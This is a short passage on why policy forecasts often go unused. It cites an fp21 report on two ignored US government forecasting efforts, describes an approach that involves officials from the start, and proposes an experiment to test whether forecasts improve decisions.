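A forecast that scores well also doesn't help if policymakers ignore it. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two American government forecasting efforts, one of them run for the director of national intelligence, which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. Agachi and colleagues, who call their approach exploratory, try to avoid this by involving officials from the start and timing briefings to fit the officials' planning. To test whether the approach improves decisions, a government could give some teams of officials a diagnosis alone and others a diagnosis with forecasts, and have both groups decide in advance which safeguards they would buy and what evidence would change their minds.
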